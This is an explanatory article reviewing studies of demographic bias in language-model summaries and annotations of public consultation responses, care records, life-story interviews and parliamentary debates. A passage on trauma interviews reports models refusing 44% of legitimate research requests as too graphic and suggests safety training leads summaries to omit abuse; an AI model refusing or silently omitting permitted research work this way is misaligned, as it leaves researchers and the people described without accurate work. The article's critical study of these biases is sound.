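*When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices* gives a much bleaker account. This abstract from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, describes a test in which models summarise each of 10,000 federal comments, first without any information about the writer and then with profiles that vary in age, gender, education, political affiliation and location.

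The abstract reports that gendered wording such as "She urges" appeared only for women, that some summaries used weaker terms than others for the same point, and that the framing changed with the writer's politics. It also introduces a Democratic Representation Index, on which 1 means demographic neutrality. The models averaged below 0.5, which the abstract describes as citizens receiving less than half of equal representation.

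The conflict with Kim and colleagues is smaller than it first appears. A model that writes "she urges" for Mary and "the commenter urges" for Michael does treat them differently, but a pronoun would barely change scores for similarity, sentiment, length or reading level. The two findings can both be true, and a model that uses the pronoun can still convey all of Mary's argument.

The index is harder to reconcile with a null result, most likely because of how it measures bias. It appears to be based partly on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution would have to shift to match another. As with MIRAGE's main measure, random variation alone would keep this distance above zero. A comparison with unlabelled summaries would also count changes that affect everyone equally. Kim and colleagues found that such changes were larger than the gap between jobs, so a model could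 score badly on this kind of index while treating men and women alike. The abstract gives no formula, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

Prompts may play a role too. The abstract does not quote its prompt, and a profile with someone's age, education and politics is a much stronger cue than a name and a job. But the simplest reason for caution is that the abstract describes its results as coming from "initial testing" and gives neither the number of comments behind the index nor a margin of error. For now, the 182-comment study is better evidence on gender. It did not vary the writer's politics, but experiments on other tasks make the abstract's claim about politics quite believable.

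### When the model has to judge

Labelling stance gives a model more room than summarising does to use what it knows about the speaker.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated an experiment that the political scientists Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer ran with human coders in 2018. The coders read 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and labelled each one positive, negative or neutral. The researchers varied the party named in the statement, so "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" might become "We Greens stand for" such a policy, or might name the far-right Freedom Party instead. Two GPT and two Llama models labelled every statement ten times with each of four parties named and ten times with none, and the analysis used the majority label.

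Naming the Greens raised the chance of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points. Naming the Freedom Party lowered it by 15.9 points and raised the chance of a "negative" label by 17.2 points. The human coders had also reacted to these two parties' names, but not to that of the centre-left Social Democrats, which made the models 6.7 points more likely to choose "positive".

Vallejo Vera and Driggers conclude that party names influenced the models more than the human coders. They compare a 46-point effect of the Greens' name on the models with a 22-point effect on the coders. But the 46 points and the 13.9 points come from the same data, analysed with and without an adjustment for differences between statements. The adjusted method also tends to give larger effects for more consistent coders, and a language model at its least random setting is far more consistent than ten people. The effect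 of the Social Democrats' name is firmer evidence of a difference, because the estimate for the human coders was zero.

Whether using the party name is an error depends on the codebook. Someone who knows the Freedom Party's record has reason to suspect that "objective" means "restrictive". This knowledge helps if the task is to establish the party's position, but interferes if the task is to code what the sentence says. Consultation responses should nearly always be coded for what they say, since the council is asking residents what they think and does not want a guess based on what people like them usually think.

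The party name also changed how well a model matched the human coders. On Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance, GPT-4o's agreement with them was 0.68 for statements with the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 for those with the Freedom Party's. A council that tested its model only on one group's comments could therefore misjudge how it handles another's.

#### Views that don't fit the speaker

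In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) tested a broader range of subjects. Four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source. In the others, the prompt attributed the statement to a person of unspecified nationality, a person from France, China or the United States, or an AI model.

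Without a source, average agreement was above 90%. When the author was "a person from China", it fell in all four models. The drop was largest for DeepSeek, which is itself Chinese, at 6.2 points across all topics. On politics and international relations it was much larger:

| Model | Change in agreement for "a person from China", compared with no source |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
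| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral | −4.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

In one case, DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 85% when told that "a person" wrote it and 0% when told that the author was from China. Its reasoning was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2 rated a statement in favour of universal public healthcare 95% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was from the United States, because the view did not fit the American system.

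Germani and Spitale argue from such cases that the models associated people with their government's position and marked down statements that departed from it, rather than being biased against Chinese people as such. The other results fit this explanation fairly well. The models showed no visible anti-Chinese effect on environmental topics, and on the war in Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with statements attributed to Chinese authors and slightly less with those attributed to Americans. The researchers also suggest that developers may have trained the models to be careful around official positions. Both explanations could be true, especially for DeepSeek.

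No council would ask a model to rate its own agreement with a statement. Models also wrote the statements, which were therefore probably tidier than real consultation responses. Still, the mechanism is worrying for anyone who holds an unexpected view. If a taxi driver supports closing Station Street to cars, a model might label the comment "unclear" because taxi drivers usually object. As far as the evidence here shows, nobody has tested this on consultation responses, but it would be easy to do.

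Social status can influence a model's judgement too. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, had GPT-4o-mini review ten scientific papers under the names of invented authors from four real universities. The model gave the same paper a lower quality score when its author came from a less prestigious university, in the physical, biological and social sciences. The effects on recommendations to reject a paper were smaller and mostly not significant under stricter statistical tests. As with the street vendor, status had a more consistent effect than race or gender. The two studies share a researcher, Jieshu Wang, so they are not fully independent.

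### Is it enough to remove names and jobs?

Hiding a name or job title stops a model from reacting to it. If staff are unsure whether a label matters, they can run the same question with and without the source, as the University of Zurich advises in *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a news release about the source-framing study. In a consultation, a person should read the responses whose codes change between the two runs.

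Removing identity from the text itself is much harder. Kim and colleagues used keyword searches and name-recognition software to find identity signals, GPT-4o Mini to remove them and Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the result. They had planned to verify 10 to 15% of the comments by hand, but the automated redaction needed so much correction that they reviewed every comment. Even so, the typical case they present still begins "As Evangelical Christians", so every version given to the model revealed the writer's religion.

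They could also discard comments that no longer made sense after redaction, which a public body can't do. They replaced the names of specific places with phrases such as "the local watershed", but a consultation about Station Street has to keep the street's name because the street is its subject.

A model can recognise some authors without being given any personal details. When Howell and colleagues removed the names from their ten papers, GPT-4o-mini still identified who wrote six of them. Earlier drafts and media coverage had entered its training data, and the researchers had to alter titles and abstracts before the model stopped recognising the papers. Most residents are not at risk of this, but a charity or developer that publishes its consultation response, or campaigns on the same points for years, may well be recognisable.

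The dialect experiments by Hofmann and colleagues had already shown that models can react to writing style when no name or job is given. *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices* claims that models infer education from writing style and favour professional language, but its abstract includes no data on this. The spelling test does not settle the question either, because random mistakes are different from a dialect, which has its own grammar and vocabulary.

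A council could have a model rewrite every comment in standard English before the analysis. This would hide each commenter's style but add another step where a model could misread the cleaner's sarcasm.

Leaving names and jobs out of the prompt is still worthwhile when the codebook does not need them. The council should store them in a separate file rather than delete them, because without them nobody can check whether the model misreads cleaners more often than lawyers.

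## What changes when a model summarises people's lives and needs?

A care record is about one particular person, and nearly every sentence in it contains "he" or "she", whereas a consultation response usually makes sense without its author's name. The reader of a care record summary may also be deciding how much help the person it describes gets. Kim and colleagues found no clear gender effect in summaries of public comments, but in a similar test on care records, one of two models from 2024 described men's needs more plainly than women's.

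### Care records with the gender swapped

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) reports a counterfactual test on real records from a London council. The records were "pen portraits", social workers' descriptions of an older person's needs at the time of an assessment. Rickman kept portraits of 200 to 500 words and dropped any that would make no sense with the gender changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Rickman also dropped portraits that mentioned domestic violence, so the test leaves out some of the cases where gender matters most. The final sample was 617 people with an average age of 82.5.

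Llama 3 corrected the spelling in each portrait and then wrote a second version with the gender changed, turning "Mrs Smith" into "Mr Smith" and "lady" into "gentleman". A program checked that the two versions matched sentence by sentence in their number of words, apart from the gendered ones. Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings. Two of them, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, date from 2024. The other two, Meta's BART and Google's T5, are much simpler models from 2019 that served as a benchmark. This produced 617 × 2 × 4 × 6 = 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (The university's press release, LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), gives 29,616 as the number of pairs, which is twice the real figure.)

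Rickman first compared sentiment using two programs. SiEBERT labelled each sentence positive or negative, and Regard gave it a score between 0 and 1. Rickman dropped a third program because a preliminary check showed that it scored the male and female portraits differently before any model had summarised them.

Rickman next compared themes by listing words about physical health, mental health, physical appearance and subjective judgements ("dirty", "rude") and counting them in the summaries. Both versions of a portrait contain these words equally often, so a consistent gap between their summaries must come from the summariser. Finally, Rickman counted every dictionary word separately and reported only those whose frequency differed in two statistical tests.

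| Model | Physical health words (women / men) | Mental health words (women / men) | Share of positive sentences, women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 14,391 / 15,065 | 3,351 / 3,623 | +4.2 points |
| Llama 3 | 13,696 / 13,618 | 2,930 / 2,912 | −0.6 points |
| BART | 6,735 / 6,734 | 1,608 / 1,704 | +0.9 points |
| T5 | 5,568 / 5,640 | 1,426 / 1,379 | −1.0 points |

Gemma used about 5% more physical health words and 8% more mental health words for men than for women, the only statistically significant word gaps in the table. Its summaries of women were also more positive, which is a problem for a woman who needs care, because a positive summary of a serious condition understates it. However, sentiment is an unreliable measure here. The scores from the two programs that measured it were barely correlated (0.09), and the programs gave opposite results for BART, although they gave the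 same result for Gemma.

### What Gemma did differently

The differences are clearer in individual words. Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It used "despite" more often for women (753 times, compared with 478 for men), typically to say that a woman was managing despite her condition.

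One pair of summaries describes the same 84-year-old living alone, once as a man and once as a woman. The man has "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The woman's summary reads: "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, the man went into hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

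These differences could mean that Gemma left things out for women or made things up for men. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms that were absent from the original portraits and found only 18 invented ones, 11 of them in summaries of women. The differences therefore come mostly from omissions and vaguer wording in the women's summaries.

Any single pair of summaries is weak evidence, because the models ran at their default settings, where two summaries of the same text will differ, and because Rickman chose the published pairs to illustrate the pattern. The totals are much better evidence, and about 400 invented case notes produced a similar pattern. Not every word fits it, since Gemma also used "able" more often for men (848 times, against 689 for women). "Disabled", the first word in LSE's list of telling words, appeared 18 times for men and once for women. That ratio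 is striking, but the word appeared in at most 19 of Gemma's 7,404 summaries.

The largest difference was in the word "text", which Gemma used 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men, because it often opened a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs" where a man's began "Mr Smith has care needs". Several of the length limits were very short, and the shortest was 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words. Such an opening takes up much of that space, so it may account for some of the missing health words. Rickman found that the gender gap in sentiment did not depend on the length limit, which counts against this explanation. Testing whether the gap in health words depends on the limit would settle it. If the opening is the cause, telling the model to begin with the person's needs might remove part of the gap.

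Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure, down to individual words. This shows that the method does not produce gaps from random variation alone, and that a model of the same generation and about the same size can do the task evenly. It does not prove that Llama 3 is unbiased. Llama 3 had written both versions of every portrait, which might have made it unusually easy for the model to treat them alike. Word counts also miss rare but damaging sentences. BART added to one woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs" and left this out for the otherwise identical man. "Unwise" appeared 12 times for women and 5 times for men, too few for a significant difference, but as Rickman points out, one such sentence could change what a care professional does. Rickman also cites work that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia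 content.

### Would it change anyone's care?

Nobody knows yet whether biased summaries would change the care people receive, because Rickman measured only the summaries, and no social worker made a decision based on them. It is reasonable to worry that they would, since councils allocate care by need and a manager who has never met the person may rely on the summary. An in-person assessment would correct some of the false impression, though Rickman doubts it would correct all of it.

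It is also unclear whether any council used Gemma. LSE said in August 2025 that more than half of England's local authorities were using language models to support social workers, but that nobody could say which ones. Some press coverage overlooked this uncertainty. Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says* opens by saying that the systems used by more than half of councils underplay women's health concerns, which the study did not show.

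In the same article, Google said that its teams would examine the findings, and that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma when the third was already available. According to the magazine, Google has never suggested using Gemma for medical purposes. The point about generations is fair, but a council cannot learn from it how its own tool behaves.

Nobody seems to have repeated the care-record test on newer models. The closest test is in *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025), which swapped the gender of people in news articles and scored eight models on what their summaries included and invented. On a scale where 1 is the fairest, GPT-4.1 scored 0.30 and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.43, while a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.75. Llama 3.1 8B, which is closely related to the model that treated men and women alike in the care records, scored 0.49. These scores can't be converted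 into a number of missing diagnoses, and news is very different from social care, but they suggest that a council can't assume a newer or larger model is free of the problem. Rickman published the code and the invented case notes, so a council or its supplier could run the original test on its own tool without exposing anyone's records.

### Comparing a life story with its summary

Swapping pronouns works for a 300-word portrait, but not for an hour of someone talking about motherhood or growing up in a Black neighbourhood, where the speaker's identity is part of the story. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) instead compared each summary with its transcript and looked at whether the changes differed by the speaker's race and gender.

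The researchers used interviews from a long-running American study in which adults describe their lives as chapters of a book. The analysis covered 154 people, of whom 57% were white, 43% were Black and nearly two-thirds were women. The average transcript had about 3,500 words. Three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 7B) each wrote five summaries per person. The prompt asked for five to seven sentences on how the person finds meaning in life, followed by a list of core values. The researchers treated these values as themes.

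Some of the measures compare wording and meaning. Others use word lists that psychologists have built for topics such as family, work and leisure, or for qualities such as warmth and competence. For each of these qualities, the researchers calculated the relative change:

2 × (summary score − transcript score) ÷ (|summary score| + |transcript score|)

If words about family make up 2% of what a woman said and 3% of her summary, the change is 2 × (3 − 2) ÷ (3 + 2), or 0.4. The researchers averaged these changes within each group and tested whether the averages differed.

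Summaries reused people's own words to a similar degree for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Both Llama models' summaries were closer in meaning to the original accounts for white men than for some other groups, and Qwen's summaries were furthest from the originals for Black men. All three models added more warmth to Black men's stories than to those of some other groups, and white men's stories gained the most in competence. The summaries also tended to describe Black women at work and white women at leisure.

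These comparisons are weaker than a counterfactual test because different people told different stories. The formula can also create a gap. Suppose the share of family words in a man's text also rises by one percentage point, but from 4% to 5%. His change is 2 × 1 ÷ 9, or 0.22, about half the woman's, although the model added the same amount for both. A group that already talks a lot about family could therefore seem to have less emphasis added. The results don't show that the models were reacting to race or gender, though a distortion from any cause is a problem for someone using the summaries to compare groups.

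#### Telling the model who is speaking

Subbiah and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by generating every summary again with a line such as "The interviewee is a Black man" added to the prompt and the transcript unchanged. For each theme, they calculated the share of people in a group for whom it appeared in at least one of the five summaries, then subtracted the share without the line from the share with it. If "personal growth" came up for 15 of 25 men with the line and 20 without it, the shift would be −20 percentage points.

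When the identity was stated, Llama 3.1 8B listed "hard work" more often for white men and less often for white women. Llama 3.2 3B listed "perseverance" less often for Black women. All three models were less likely to list self-awareness or some form of personal growth for Black men.

The result for Black men is the most convincing because it recurs across models from two companies. The others could easily be chance. Twenty themes, four groups and three models make 240 comparisons. At the 95% confidence level, about a dozen of these would look like significant increases even if the added line had no effect, and about as many would look like significant decreases. The paper mentions no correction for multiple comparisons.

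Subbiah and colleagues combine all these results into a **positionality portrait**, a chart of what a given model tends to amplify or lose for each group in a given set of interviews. It is named after the positionality statement, in which qualitative researchers explain how their own background may have shaped their reading of other people's lives. Subbiah and colleagues want researchers to publish a portrait whenever they use a model to help interpret what participants said. This is a good idea, although a chart that shows only which differences were significant can make a tiny shift look large. Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that many of the shifts are small and that some of the models may still be "good enough" to use, but they are more doubtful about using them to compare experiences across racial groups or to study men's emotions.

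### What three readers thought of the summaries

One PhD student and two undergraduate research assistants in psychology, all of whom already worked with these interviews, read eight of them in full, two from each group. Two or three raters scored the summaries of each interview from 1 to 4 for accuracy and for how competent the person seemed, and marked any stereotypes.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
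|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Black / white interviewees | 2.92 / 3.33 | 2.88 / 2.54 | 2.71 / 2.71 |
| Accuracy, men / women | 2.71 / 3.54 | 2.46 / 2.96 | 2.50 / 2.92 |
| Competence, Black / white interviewees | 2.79 / 3.67 | 3.33 / 3.46 | 2.96 / 2.92 |
| Racial stereotypes, Black / white interviewees | 21% / 0% | 8% / 0% | 21% / 0% |
| Gender stereotypes, men / women | 33% / 8% | 25% / 8% | 33% / 12% |

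For every model, the readers rated summaries of men less accurate than summaries of women. They also found more gender stereotypes in the summaries of men. Accuracy ratings showed no consistent pattern by race. The readers rated one model's summaries more accurate for White interviewees, another's less accurate for them, and the third's equally accurate across races. For all three models, the readers marked racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black interviewees.

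With only four people on each side of any comparison, one unusual interview can produce a gap. If the readers rated one summary per interview, one objection from one of the three readers would give a group of four people a rate of 8% for stereotypes. The readers also agreed only moderately, giving the same rating 58% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.44. When the researchers counted only which half of the scale a rating fell in, agreement rose to 74% and kappa to 0.49.

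Subbiah and colleagues suggest that more powerful models may learn subtler biases, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama drew more stereotype marks than the 3-billion one, but eight interviews are too few to support that. The much larger commercial models are untested on this material because the agreement protecting the interviewees ruled out sending their words to an outside company. Rickman also had to work on modest hardware in a secure environment. Published evidence is therefore more likely to come from small models when the text is more private.

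### Lost deaths, happy endings and missing reasons

The readers' written comments are more informative than their ratings. Their most consistent complaint was that the models left out or glossed over the worst things that had happened to people. Summaries of one interview repeatedly omitted a brother's death. Another summary did not mention that the speaker had been molested as a child, though she had discussed it at length. A third reported the murder of the speaker's father as a flat statement of fact. These comments call for some caution because the readers mistakenly assumed that the summaries covered the whole interview, and the researchers had to discard two rating questions about omissions for this reason. The complaint was still common after the researchers checked the comments by hand and removed those that did not apply to the life-chapters section.

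Subbiah and colleagues suspect that safety training, which teaches models to avoid disturbing material, may explain the omission of abuse. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. It tested whether two small Llama models, including the same Llama 3.1 8B, could find themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived gun violence. On average, the models refused 44% of requests, most often on the grounds that the descriptions of violence were too graphic, even though the prompts made clear that this was research. Zhu and colleagues call the result "narrative erasure". The best runs still found every main theme that the human coders had found, since a theme that recurs across 21 interviews can survive the loss of many passages, but one man's account of being shot may be lost. A refusal at least leaves a visible gap, whereas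 a summary that omits the abuse looks complete.

The models also made lives sound better than they had been. Resilience, family and personal growth were the most common themes overall. The prompt probably encouraged this, because asking how someone finds meaning in life invites an uplifting answer. But one published summary was more positive than the question required. In a human's summary of the same interview, a woman remembers her parents' money troubles, her brothers' serious illnesses, and feeling so overwhelmed in training for her first position that she turned it down. Llama 3.1 8B left out all three hardships and described a "happy and relatively simple childhood" and a secretary who excelled and became a top performer. The woman did call her childhood very happy, and Llama's summary was much shorter than the human one and left out some pleasant memories too.

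Models show a similar pattern when they invent stories. According to *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), stories that models write about disabled people are full of pride, victory and personal growth, while the comparison stories tend to describe an ordinary day. If summaries do the same, a disabled resident's complaint about a broken lift could become a tale of determination, which would also understate the resident's need. No study cited here has tested this.

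Newer models change people's tone as well. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports that when models including GPT-5.4 rewrite personal narratives, they use fewer contractions, longer words and less first person. Someone who asks for an improved text may want some of these changes, but a researcher studying how people talk about a break-up would not.

The most serious errors involved lost context. One man described doing well at school and then sliding into addiction for reasons connected with his family. According to a summary, his entire life had revolved around addiction. A Black interviewee described growing up in Black communities with few chances for good experiences with white people, and a model interpreted this as "hatred for white people". In both cases, the model turned a person's circumstances into a flaw in their character. Asking for a quotation to support every claim about someone's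 attitudes would help catch this kind of error, because a reader could see that the interviewee had talked about the communities they grew up in rather than hatred.

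## Do summaries of large discussions leave out minority opinions?

A summary of 300 comments has to leave out most of what people wrote, and it is most likely to leave out views that few people hold.

### Why common views win

Suppose the council wants the 300 Station Street comments condensed into 200 words. If three residents say that moving the bus stop would make them walk in the dark, their proportional share of the summary is two words. The summariser must either give them a whole sentence, which is more than their share, or leave them out. A person or model trying to reflect the general mood will tend to leave them out.

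Repetition and averaging can also lead language models to favour common views. If 100 residents make the same point, it appears in the prompt 100 times in slightly different words. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) note that many summarising systems treat frequency as a sign of importance. They also argue that a model has to settle disagreements while it writes, because it must turn contradictory comments into one coherent text. It often does so by averaging, so a summary of comments from 200 supporters and 100 opponents says that residents were "generally positive".

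Leaving out minority opinions becomes demographic bias when a group holds a distinctive view. Suppose 15 of the 300 residents work early or night shifts. Twelve of them object to moving the bus stop, as do six other residents, for a total of 18 people, or 6%. A summary that omits the objection leaves out the view of 80% of the shift workers but only 2% of everyone else. This can happen without any information about who wrote each comment, so hiding names and jobs would not prevent it. A counterfactual test would not detect it either, because the model would omit the objection no matter who signed it.

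### What a fair summary would contain

People may disagree about whether leaving out minority opinions is unfair. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes two standards. Under **ratio fairness**, each group's views take up the same share of the summary as of the original texts. Under **equal fairness**, every group gets the same space, whatever its size. Equal space can mislead readers about how common a view is, and *WARP* (2026) includes a grading instruction to penalise answers that give a 10% minority the same weight as a 70% majority.

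For a regulator who has to answer every significant comment, a summary should include each substantive point at least once and roughly how many people made it. Neither standard suits this purpose.

Zhang and colleagues used the ratio standard to test nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4. They called a summary unfair if any group got less than 80% of its proportional share. By this measure, 80% of GPT-4's summaries of tweets about the 2016 US election were unfair to at least one of three groups: pro-Republican, pro-Democratic or neutral tweets. This test is strict because adding or removing one sentence can change the result for a short summary.

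Zhang and colleagues report that human summaries of product reviews were even less fair than GPT-3.5's, but that depends on how one matches a summary to its sources. When matching was based on shared words, 95% of the human summaries of Amazon reviews were rated unfair, compared with 68% of GPT-3.5's. With BARTScore, a method that compares meaning and that the researchers had tuned to agree with human raters, the figures were 92% and 93%. It is therefore hard to say whether people's or models' summaries are less fair, but people clearly leave views out too.

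### An early warning from Polis

Polis is an online platform where participants post short statements and vote on each other's. It groups people by how they vote and looks for statements with support in every group, which stops a large group from outvoting a small one. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) warned that if a language model summarised these conversations, its political biases could affect what it emphasises, and its summaries might not capture the full range of views.

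In a pilot, researchers had Claude summarise a 2018 conversation among about 2,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky. The summaries agreed with the researchers' own reading, and were more detailed when Claude read the whole conversation at once instead of in batches. Claude also voted on the residents' statements, and its votes were closer to those of the more socially progressive of the town's two opinion groups.

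Those votes don't show that the summaries favoured that group, because Small and colleagues did not measure coverage. One summary does illustrate the risk, though. It listed the popular topics one by one, then covered the rest in a sentence about "lighthearted or isolated comments", so a mayor who read it would not learn what any of those comments said.

### Measuring coverage with DeliberationBank

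*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a dataset for measuring how well summaries represent individual participants. The researchers recruited 300 Americans for each of ten questions and collected 3,000 written opinions. Five questions asked people to take a side, for example on tariffs or refugees, and five were open-ended, such as how AI had changed their lives.

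Five models then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their own view, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with a second summary.

The researchers could not ask people to judge every summary against every opinion, so they trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict human judgements. Given a question, an opinion and a summary, it scores each quality from 0 to 1. They used it to grade summaries by 18 models. GPT-5 Mini came first with an average of 0.622, and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B came last with 0.550. The researchers prompted the models for "an overall summary of the comments" without mentioning rare views, so the results reflect the models' default behaviour.

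#### Two definitions of a minority

For the questions on tariffs and AI, Zhu, Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions each and identified minorities in two ways.

- **Self-identified minorities** were people who said that their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The researchers counted those who were not sure as part of the majority.
- **Detected minorities** were opinions that software marked as unusual. It sorted the opinions by stance or topic and looked for those with few others close to them in meaning, compared with the opinions around them. On tariffs it marked 108.

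As a control, the researchers also picked a random group of opinions that made up the same proportion as the detected minority. The table shows how much lower each group scored than everyone else on representativeness, the measure closest to coverage.

| Group | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identified minority | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Detected minority | 0.03 | 0.04 |
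| Random group | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.001 to 0.002 |

The researchers then ran the detection software on all ten questions, each with 300 opinions. The average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for random groups. The gap ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across models, so choosing a better model would barely have helped.

The two definitions pick out almost entirely different people. On each question, under 10% of the opinions that met either definition met both. The researchers also give an "intersection rate" of 1.8% for tariffs. If that is a share of all 1,000 opinions, 18 people were in both groups, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Feeling that you are in the minority is therefore only very weakly related to writing something unusual.

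In the published examples, one self-identified minority participant was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, which is a fairly ordinary position. Another participant, whom the software detected as a minority, used AI to help ferment kombucha. A policy summary can reasonably leave out that detail, so some of the gap for detected minorities comes from appropriate omissions. But the software also marked someone who argued that tariffs restart conversations about race, an argument readers might well want to know about, whether or not they find it convincing.

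#### How much does a gap of 0.03 matter?

The 0-to-1 scale makes the gap look smaller than it is. Comparisons between summaries ranged from −1 to 7, so the researchers converted every judgement by adding 1 and dividing by 8. Ratings from 1 to 5 therefore become 0.25 to 0.75. A gap of 0.03 equals about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, as if one in four minority participants had rated the summary a full point lower. The largest gap, 0.08, equals nearly two-thirds of a point.

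The best and worst of the 18 models differed by between 0.05 and 0.1 on representativeness. The drop in representativeness for participants with unusual opinions is a substantial part of that gap, which separates a leading model from one small enough to run on a phone.

These findings depend on the accuracy of the judge model, DeliberationJudge, whose scores correlated with human judgements at only about 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement. General-purpose models did worse, and with only the instructions they never exceeded 0.4 on any quality. With five worked examples, GPT-5 reached 0.42 on representativeness, compared with 0.50 for DeliberationJudge. On two topics outside its training data, school phone bans and remote work, DeliberationJudge's correlation fell to 0.20, which is too low to rely on it for consultations on new topics.

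A correlation of 0.48 weakens the group comparison less than it might seem. If the judge's errors are random, they mostly cancel out across hundreds of opinions, which is why the random groups barely differ. A judge that gives near-average scores in uncertain cases could also make a real gap look smaller. The highest achievable correlation is unclear, because only one person judged each combination of opinion and summary, and it is unknown how closely two people with the same view would agree.

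The bigger worry is that the judge's errors may differ between groups. The judge may give low scores to vague or eccentric opinions even when the summary covers them, because such opinions are hard to match to any text. Self-identified minorities often wrote hesitantly, and detected minorities are unusual by definition. The random control can't rule this out, because random groups contain the normal mix of vague and clear opinions. The researchers could test this with existing data by running their detection software on the opinions of the 4,500 human raters and checking whether those with unusual opinions gave the summaries lower ratings themselves.

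For now, it is believable that summaries leave out minority opinions, because the result recurs across models and questions and is what one would expect when a long discussion is shortened, but how much they leave out is much less certain.

#### Does the order of comments matter?

The introduction to the DeliberationBank paper lists "order bias" among its findings, but its appendix reports none. Zhu, Yang and colleagues had two models summarise the first 500 and then all 1,000 opinions on each of the two questions, and how well the summaries represented an opinion did not consistently rise or fall with its position in the list. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) still cites the study as showing that summaries are sensitive to input order.

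### Who gets left out of a parliamentary debate?

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) found that the order of speeches mattered a great deal when models summarised European Parliament debates. The study used 1,242 speeches from 50 debates held in 2005 and 2006, a period for which both the original speeches and official English translations exist. Five models each summarised every debate from both versions with four methods, which produced 2,000 summaries.

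The researchers tested whether a reader could tell from the summary what each speaker had said. They had another model, Qwen3, extract everything the summary attributed to a given speaker, then compared this with the speaker's original speech using BERTScore, which measures how closely two texts match in meaning. If the summary never mentioned the speaker, the score was zero. Three people checked the extractions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them correct.

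A toy debate about office spending shows why comparing speaker by speaker is better than comparing the whole summary with the whole debate. John wants more doughnuts, Paul thinks they are a waste of money, and Ringo prefers pastries. If a summary swaps John's and Paul's positions, the whole-text score falls only from 0.79 to 0.72, while the speaker-by-speaker score falls from 0.77 to 0.50. The speaker-by-speaker measure is still crude, because a legitimate paraphrase of the same debate scores 0.56, only slightly better than the swapped summary.

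#### Speaking order

The table gives the expected scores for the first speaker, a speaker in the middle and the last speaker, calculated from Cunningham and colleagues' published regression coefficients. In the basic method, the model summarises the whole debate in one step. They tried to fix the bias with the two-level method.

| Model | One step: first / middle / last | Two-level: first / middle / last |
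|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.44 / 0.47 / 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 / 0.17 / 0.22 | 0.38 / 0.26 / 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 / 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.26 / 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.14 / 0.08 / 0.19 | 0.15 / 0.15 / 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.09 / 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.10 / 0.09 / 0.09 |

The Claude models covered the opening speakers best. The two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma, covered the last speakers best and left out many of those in the middle altogether. GPT-5's coverage was much more even, though slightly better for early speakers.

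This does not necessarily contradict the DeliberationBank result. If a model gives little weight to the middle of a list of 1,000 opinions on tariffs, its summary still represents most of the people there, because they agree with someone near the beginning or end. In this test, however, a member of parliament does not count as represented when the summary attributes the same argument to a colleague. Order should therefore matter most in minutes of meetings, where readers need to know who said what, and for a view that only one person raised, halfway through.

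#### Language and party

Speakers of languages with less text online, which the researchers estimated from the number of Wikipedia articles, got lower scores than English speakers. The effect was smaller than that of speaking order and clearest in the Claude models. The penalty also appeared when the models summarised only the official English translations, so a weaker understanding of languages such as Estonian cannot fully explain it.

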